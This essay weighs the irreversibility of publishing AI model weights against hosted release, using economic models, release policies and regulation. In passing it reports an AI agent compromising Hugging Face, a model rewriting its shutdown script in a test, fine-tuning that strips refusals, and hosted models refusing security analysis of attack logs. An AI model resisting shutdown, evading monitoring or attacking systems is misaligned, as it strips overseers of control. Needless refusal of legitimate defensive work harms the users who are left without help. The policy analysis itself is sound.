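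*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains the idea with two periods. Suppose a town can build on a wetland now or wait. Building now earns 3 in the first period (these numbers are invented too). In the second period the buildings are equally likely to earn 10 or lose 8, and nobody can restore the wetland.

- If the town builds now, it can expect 3 + 5 − 4 = 4.
- If it waits but learns nothing, it can expect 5 − 4 = 1 from building later.
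- If it waits and learns which outcome is coming, it builds only in the good case and can expect 5.

The town should wait if it can learn something by waiting, and otherwise build now. The quasi-option value is 4, which is the value of waiting with the information minus the value of waiting without it. A planner who used only the average result for the second period would leave this value out and build too soon.

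An irreversible choice can still be right. If building now earned 5 in the first period instead of 3, it would be worth 6 in total and the town should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher, quoted by Fisher and Hanemann, likewise say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

Later economists asked whether the case for waiting also holds when the choice is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than people had recognized, but not always. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, and the original result is most secure for choices of that kind.

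The harder question for AI is how the developer would learn. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information people can get without developing a site from information they can get only by developing it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants while it stands, but an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger.

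A developer can learn about the upper limit of a model's capabilities before publishing it, as OpenAI did by attacking gpt-oss. But it can't observe what strangers will do with the weights until they have them. An oil company that doesn't know what is underground can drill one exploratory well and stop. A developer can't test public release on 1% of the public, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on to everyone else. It could publish a smaller model first and see how people use it, though they would probably find other uses for a more capable one.

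### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. When a technology is new, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow".

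*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now the pollution is obvious and change is difficult, partly because so much else has come to depend on cars. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He advised people to favor decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and fix cheaply, and he accepted that this flexibility usually costs money.

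Society lost control over cars gradually, as people learned more about their effects. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights without hosting the model first gives up most of its control on the first day, when it knows least about how people will use the model. Hosting it first delays that loss until the developer knows a little more.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice depends on the kind of prediction he thought impossible. Nobody can tell how much to give up to make mistakes correctable without some idea of how often they will happen and how bad they will be. For example, the delay in the staged release is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.55%. But the prediction can be very rough. In the original example, staging beats both immediate publication and no release for any *p* between 0.55% and 31%, so a developer could be unsure whether its chance of error was 2% or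 20% and still make the right choice.

### Harm done before withdrawal

The example also assumes that rollback cuts the loss to 20, but the real saving depends on how quickly the provider finds the problem and acts. Suppose a wrong forecast leads to harm of 5 a week until the provider withdraws the model, up to a total of 200.

| Weeks until withdrawal | Loss if the forecast is wrong | Highest acceptable probability of error |
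|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 33% |
| 8 | 40 | 20% |
| 16 | 80 | 11% |
| 31 | 155 | 6.1% |
| 40 | 200 | 4.8% |

A provider that takes 40 weeks to respond to a fault gets no benefit from being able to withdraw the model. Anthropic took about two weeks to fix the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and many users had complained about the product. A fault that affects few people, or one that the people it harms don't notice, could last much longer.

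Some harm happens all at once. If a hosted model gives one person working instructions for a biological weapon, withdrawing the model the next day can stop it from helping anyone else, but it can't take the instructions back. The loss may already be close to 200. A developer that fears this kind of harm shouldn't accept a 33% chance of error just because it hosts the model. A guardrail that blocks the answer would help more than being able to withdraw the model afterwards.

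### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A model may also be hard to withdraw because people want to keep it. OpenAI undid the flattering update of April 2025 in about a day, but took much longer to remove GPT-4o altogether. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

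*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X from roughly the week around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, such as to a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that as users become attached to a model, the period in which its provider can easily change or remove it shrinks. This looks like Collingridge's entrenchment, except that it took about 15 months instead of decades.

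These posts can't show what most users thought. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag #keep4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement on February 13, according to Wu, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

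Even then, the withdrawal was incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said GPT-4o would remain available through the API. Wu reports that OpenAI removed one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API four days later but kept an older dated version.

OpenAI was always technically able to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but 190 days passed between its first attempt and the final retirement. If a provider took four weeks to discover that a model was harmful and another 190 days to retire it, the model would be in use for about 31 weeks. In the table, that lowers the acceptable probability of error to 6.1%, not much higher than the figure for no rollback.

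The comparison may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency. If GPT-4o had been helping people build weapons, OpenAI might have refused to restore it, and fewer users would have asked for it back. But the decision did involve safety. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". OpenAI therefore restored a model that it considered worse in that respect, and some of the people asking for it may have been the ones most affected.

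OpenAI could still reduce the risk in other ways. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Many users objected to this too, but it is an example of how a provider can use its authority to update a service when fully withdrawing a model is difficult.

### Stolen and imitated models

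Rollback can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. Suppose the chance of theft is 20%, and a wrong forecast causes the full loss of 200 if the weights are stolen. The expected loss from a wrong forecast then rises from 20 to 56, and the highest acceptable probability of error falls from 33% to about 15%.

A developer could also lose the ability to withdraw a model it never released, if someone stole it. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw its model should therefore account for the security of its servers.

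People can also imitate a hosted model without its weights, for example by training another model on its answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions shortly before GPT-4o's retirement. Wu also counted 976 posts that asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes requests for open weights. An imitation probably wouldn't have all of GPT-4o's abilities, but it could keep the warmth that users missed and any emotional reliance that came with that warmth.

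### What withholding a model costs

Keeping a model unreleased often causes a loss, because people go without a useful tool, but every calculation so far has counted that loss as zero. If the loss is 5, publishing the model irreversibly is the better choice whenever 10 − 210*p* > −5. This raises the highest acceptable probability of error from 4.8% to 7.1%.

Withholding a model can also lead to harm that can't be undone. If criminals steal a hospital's records through a software flaw that the hospital could have used the model to find, publishing the model later won't recover those records. The benefits of waiting therefore have to be weighed against the harm that happens in the meantime.

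Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A well-funded attacker may be able to steal weights or use a comparable foreign model, while a small charity's security staff may have to wait. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of *λ* a year, publishing a model of usefulness *q* now will increase the group's expected ability after *t* years by:

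*q* e^−*λt*

Suppose the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. If attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute and defenders take 17 months, publishing the model adds 0.39*q* to the attackers' expected ability after one year and 0.50*q* to the defenders'. If attackers take five years and defenders take eight months, it adds 0.82*q* to the attackers' and 0.22*q* to the defenders'. Publication also gives nearly the full benefit to amateurs who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, because they have few other options.

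Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent hosting or restricted access was best in 18.3% of them, falling to 7.7% with a narrower range of assumptions and rising to 32.3% with a wider one. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities, because the values are illustrative. Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. Commey also gives open weights a one-time penalty because nobody can recall them, but acknowledges that a hosted service can cause lasting losses too, for instance if attackers compromise the provider.

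A break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, shows how withholding model weights can hurt defenders. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had compromised parts of its systems. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, so no provider could have withdrawn it partway through.

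Commey points out that the incident doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack. It doesn't show that keeping models private is safe, either. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the break-in was one of its own unreleased research models, which it was testing internally with reduced safeguards.

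## Release rules that depend on who keeps control

If a developer needs a more accurate forecast before a release it can't undo, the rules for that release should require more evidence. DeepSeek published such a policy on December 3, 2026. The company offers its models as a hosted service and also publishes their weights, usually under a license that allows almost any use. It now approves the two separately, so a model cleared for the service doesn't automatically qualify for download.

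### DeepSeek's two approvals

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, an article from the Beijing News. For each risk, evaluators answer three questions:

1. What can the model do?
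2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

Control over the model affects the last two answers. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. That distinction is useful for a hosted model, but the owner of a downloaded copy can change its inclinations by fine-tuning it. A decision to publish weights therefore has to depend mainly on what the model can do.

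If DeepSeek intends to publish a model, it tests the model without the service's filters, which made a large difference in Concordia AI's shutdown test. It then assigns the model to a tier for each risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tiers. A "red line" is a level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
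|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

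A model can be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking, and the L3 rule then applies to its weights. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Testing the model without filters doesn't cover fine-tuned copies, so DeepSeek would also need to fine-tune the model to estimate what a determined attacker could do with it. After publishing the weights, the company monitors news and research about the model and accepts reports of problems from the public.

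### Tiers that move with other companies' models

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so an unchanged model can move to a different tier. Suppose a model scores 70 on a hacking test, while the best open-weight model scores 65 and the best closed model scores 80. That model is in L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 72, the first model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

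DeepSeek's rule makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, but an L1 model can still be dangerous. Based on Moonshot's hacking test alone, the rule would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro in L1, because Kimi scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

The boundary of L3 also moves, because a model needs more ability to reach it as closed models improve. DeepSeek could therefore publish increasingly capable models without ever having to show the margin that L3 requires. The red-line analysis at L2 should limit this if the red lines stay fixed. DeepSeek also records each model's cumulative contribution to risk, as well as its marginal one, which could help it notice many small increases adding up.

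### How large a margin L3 needs

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full margin analyses, according to ChinaTechNews. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far below a red line an L3 model has to be.

The margin should depend on how wrong the forecast might be and how high a chance of error the developer can accept. Suppose a red line corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, and the errors in DeepSeek's estimates of a model's highest possible score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. In the earlier release example, a developer could accept a 33% chance of error if it could withdraw the model, but only 4.8% if it couldn't.

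- To keep the chance of crossing the red line below 33%, the estimate must be at least 0.43 standard deviations below it, or no higher than about 57.8.
- To keep the chance below 4.8%, it must be at least 1.66 standard deviations below it, or no higher than about 51.7.

The same model, with an estimated maximum of 55, would qualify for hosting but not for publication. The calculation also assumes that the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but testers usually underestimate the maximum. If their estimates were four points too low on average, the publication limit would fall to about 47.7.

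The people who judge the margin mostly work for DeepSeek. The company's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, legal, product and operations, but it can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. But 刘 questions whether companies will enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

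Each model card, the document that accompanies a release, must summarize the test results and give the reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders can run their own tests on the published weights, but by then they can't stop the release.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines Lab prefers to gather evidence by widening access gradually. Under its July 2026 proposal, a release could begin with a few people using the model through an API, continue with monitored access for everyone, and end with open weights. Before the weights are released, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

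Thinking Machines Lab gives each kind of early access a purpose. Defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their systems, then fine-tune the model to build better defenses. Vetted researchers can study its internal workings. Monitored public use can reveal patterns of misuse that might worsen once the controls are gone.

Hosted fine-tuning, unlike an ordinary hosted stage, lets the company watch customers modify the model while it can still cut them off. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using this as a step toward open weights typically wouldn't want to restrict customers' training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. But a malicious customer who knows that the weights will be released could wait for them, so seeing little misuse during the hosted stage would be weak evidence that nobody plans to misuse the model.

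The company hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what should make it stop. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, cautious and eager developers could interpret "the most open option the evidence supports" quite differently.

Few publishers of open-weight models had described anything similar before 2026. Casper and colleagues chose the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organizations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google, and read its accompanying documents. None of the organizations mentioned staged deployment, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what people could do by tampering with the weights. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but customers and regulators couldn't rely on precautions they didn't know about.

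Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The stages may well have helped defenders prepare, but they didn't stop people from making dangerous derivatives, such as the one Hugging Face removed in October.

### Rules for a developer that has lost control

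In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for deciding whether to release open weights. It starts with an earlier framework for all advanced models and identifies the precautions that work only if the developer keeps control. For moderate-risk models, the earlier framework relied on checking customers' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people used the model. The developer loses all three when it publishes the weights.

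Tse and colleagues replace these with measures that take effect before release or that other people can carry out afterwards. The developer can filter dangerous material from the training data, for example, and websites that host models can monitor derivatives. They sort releases into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after people modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
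- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line, so the developer suspends the release.

The green zone requires a forecast that covers derivatives as well as the tested model, and DeepSeek's test without filters can't provide one. Tse and colleagues recommend attacking the model with fine-tuning and other modifications to estimate what a well-resourced group could get out of it. They also recommend testing again after any important change to the model, its tools or how it is released.

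Some argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. This is reasonable if the developer has tested only the model it plans to publish. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model to find its maximum ability, the threshold should fall by less, because the test results already include some of the danger from modification.

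The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand misuse. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if most organizations install security fixes within a day. But a publisher can't release weights only to well-prepared countries, so it would have to consider how the least prepared would cope. A model could also move into the red zone after release, for example if a new attack method made it more dangerous. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that only the wider community could then take measures, because the developer couldn't reverse the release.

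They leave loss-of-control risks out of their list of dangers that open release makes worse, saying there is no substantial evidence that it increases them. Yet Concordia AI's own test of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the model rewrote its shutdown script more often without the filters that stay on DeepSeek's servers. That is only one simulated test, but it is some evidence that publishing weights can increase loss-of-control risks too.

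### What EU law requires after release

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and stricter duties if the models pose "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

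A provider that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source license and publishes certain information about the model doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of other providers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a provider can't avoid the stricter duties by publishing the weights.

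The Act also requires providers to notify the European Commission when a model meets the test for systemic risk. According to its preamble, early notice is especially important for models that providers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, this could end official downloads but would not remove existing copies.

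A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet the stricter duties. Its Measure 4.1 commits providers to measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, which they should set using evidence that includes post-market monitoring (monitoring after release). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) presents this measure alongside companies' own policies.

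Some parts of the code depend on who has the weights. A provider's commitment to secure them ends when it publishes them, since they can no longer be stolen. The period for reporting a serious incident starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider that hosts its model might find this out from its own logs, but one that publishes the weights may never find out, so it could report fewer incidents even if its model caused more. A regulator shouldn't take a publisher's short list of incidents as evidence that its forecast was right.

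### When a modifier becomes a provider

Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model can also become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A modifier who exceeds that threshold is responsible only for the modification.

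The kinds of fine-tuning that most affect safety fall far below the one-third threshold. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained a model on about 300 million tokens, after its original training on 550 billion. The attacker would have needed roughly 600 times as much training to reach a third. The model in that experiment was too small for these duties to matter, but the comparison would be similar for a larger one. Someone who removed a model's refusals with a few hundred examples would be even further below the threshold.

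The test is easy to apply and spares small businesses from heavy duties when they adapt a model to their own emails. But it is a poor guide to when an old forecast stops being reliable, because the amount of computing is a weak indicator of how much a model's behavior has changed. A modifier below the limit may have other legal duties, for instance as the provider of a product that uses the model. But responsibility for a model that someone else has modified for harmful purposes remains unsettled, according to Tse and colleagues.

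### Policy in the United States

American policy has been more favorable to open weights. In a July 2024 report, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at the time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to restrict access if necessary.

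The NTIA thus wanted the government to do some of the monitoring that a publisher of weights can't do alone. This monitoring could help officials correct their forecasts about later models, but a restriction would come too late for weights people had already downloaded. The approach works best if danger grows gradually and earlier models show some signs of it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open weights more strongly. It describes them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and as a way to spread American technology abroad. It calls the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer." Under that approach, companies such as Thinking Machines Lab largely decide for themselves what evidence to require before an irreversible release.

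### A safety argument without the safeguards

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a useful test of how much a safety argument depends on control. The company wrote it about models it controls, and so doesn't claim that publishing their weights would be safe. The 186-page report covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

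Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the first of these for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

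The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would fare very differently if its weights became public.

| Anthropic's claim | If anyone could download the weights |
|---|---|
| The models probably lack strong covert abilities | Would largely hold at first, but better tools and further training could undermine it |
| Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and severe unknown misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm | Could hold for unmodified copies, but not for every derivative |
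| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment | Would mostly fail, because owners could run the models without Anthropic's safeguards |
| Anthropic has considered the important ways that harm could happen | Would need a new analysis covering many more users and uses |
| The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Would need a new argument, because anyone could train a copy to misbehave |

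Even the claim about covert abilities depends partly on control. A model needs considerable skill to do harm unnoticed under Anthropic's monitoring, but it may need very little on a private machine whose owner checks nothing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more the argument would then depend on limited abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it would try if it could, and a 20% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is

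0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1%

Without the safeguards, the risk rises to 0.5%. If someone also trains the model to try to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 10%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance that the model is able to cause one from 10% to 0.1%. So an argument that was good enough for a hosted model would be far too weak for open weights, even though its claim about the model's ability is equally true in both cases.

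So METR agreed with Anthropic mostly for the reasons most likely to still hold if control were lost. This isn't much comfort, because a company can't count on its next model having the same limits. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on alignment and safeguards, the parts of its argument that METR found less convincing.

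METR's October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The access was still valuable, because examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside evaluator could have tested published weights without Anthropic's permission, but would have learned nothing about how well that monitoring worked.

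### The dispute over open weights

The argument for restricting open release is strong when a model's abilities are close to a dangerous threshold. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at GovAI argued that the risks of publishing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should consider safer ways to achieve the same aims. They worried that malicious people could remove a model's safeguards and that nobody could take back released copies.

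Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They still do not call for a general ban on open-weight models. They value open weights for research and for spreading power, and want better technical protections so that people can keep those benefits.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) defends open release mainly on economic grounds, arguing that free access to expensive technology increases competition and innovation. Thinking Machines Lab says that without strong open models, a few companies would hold most of the expertise needed to understand and govern AI. Open weights can also serve people the large companies neglect, such as speakers of languages with little training data.

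Defenders of open release also point to outside scrutiny, which can improve forecasts. Research on open weights helped show how easily people can remove a model's refusals, and the findings apply to the safety training of closed models too. Defenders also often ask critics to show that a model adds to the danger from existing tools. Tse and colleagues accept the principle but note that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, so both sides are short of evidence.

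Intermediate forms of access could satisfy some of these aims. In 2023, Irene Solaiman described a range of options between fully closed and fully open release, and Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ones. For example, a developer could put part of a model on the user's machine and keep the rest on its own servers. That would preserve some control, but constant communication between the two parts would slow the model down, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another method would let people run an encrypted model only with the developer's help, but existing versions are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than modern language models have.

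Letting approved researchers download a model's weights is simpler but less secure. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the weights online. Researchers could instead examine a model on the developer's machines, with full access to its weights but no way to copy them. That would allow much of the scrutiny that defenders of openness want, provided the developer didn't choose only friendly researchers or stop them from publishing unfavorable results.

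Access that the provider controls would do much less to spread power than giving users their own copies of a model. A hospital that needs the provider's permission to use a model could lose access after a change in price, policy or relations between governments. If the hospital has its own copy, the provider can't take it away, which is a large part of the benefit to the hospital. But the provider can't take a copy away from a criminal either. Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines Lab believes captures most of the benefits of openness, doesn't resolve this conflict, because the provider can still revoke anyone's access.
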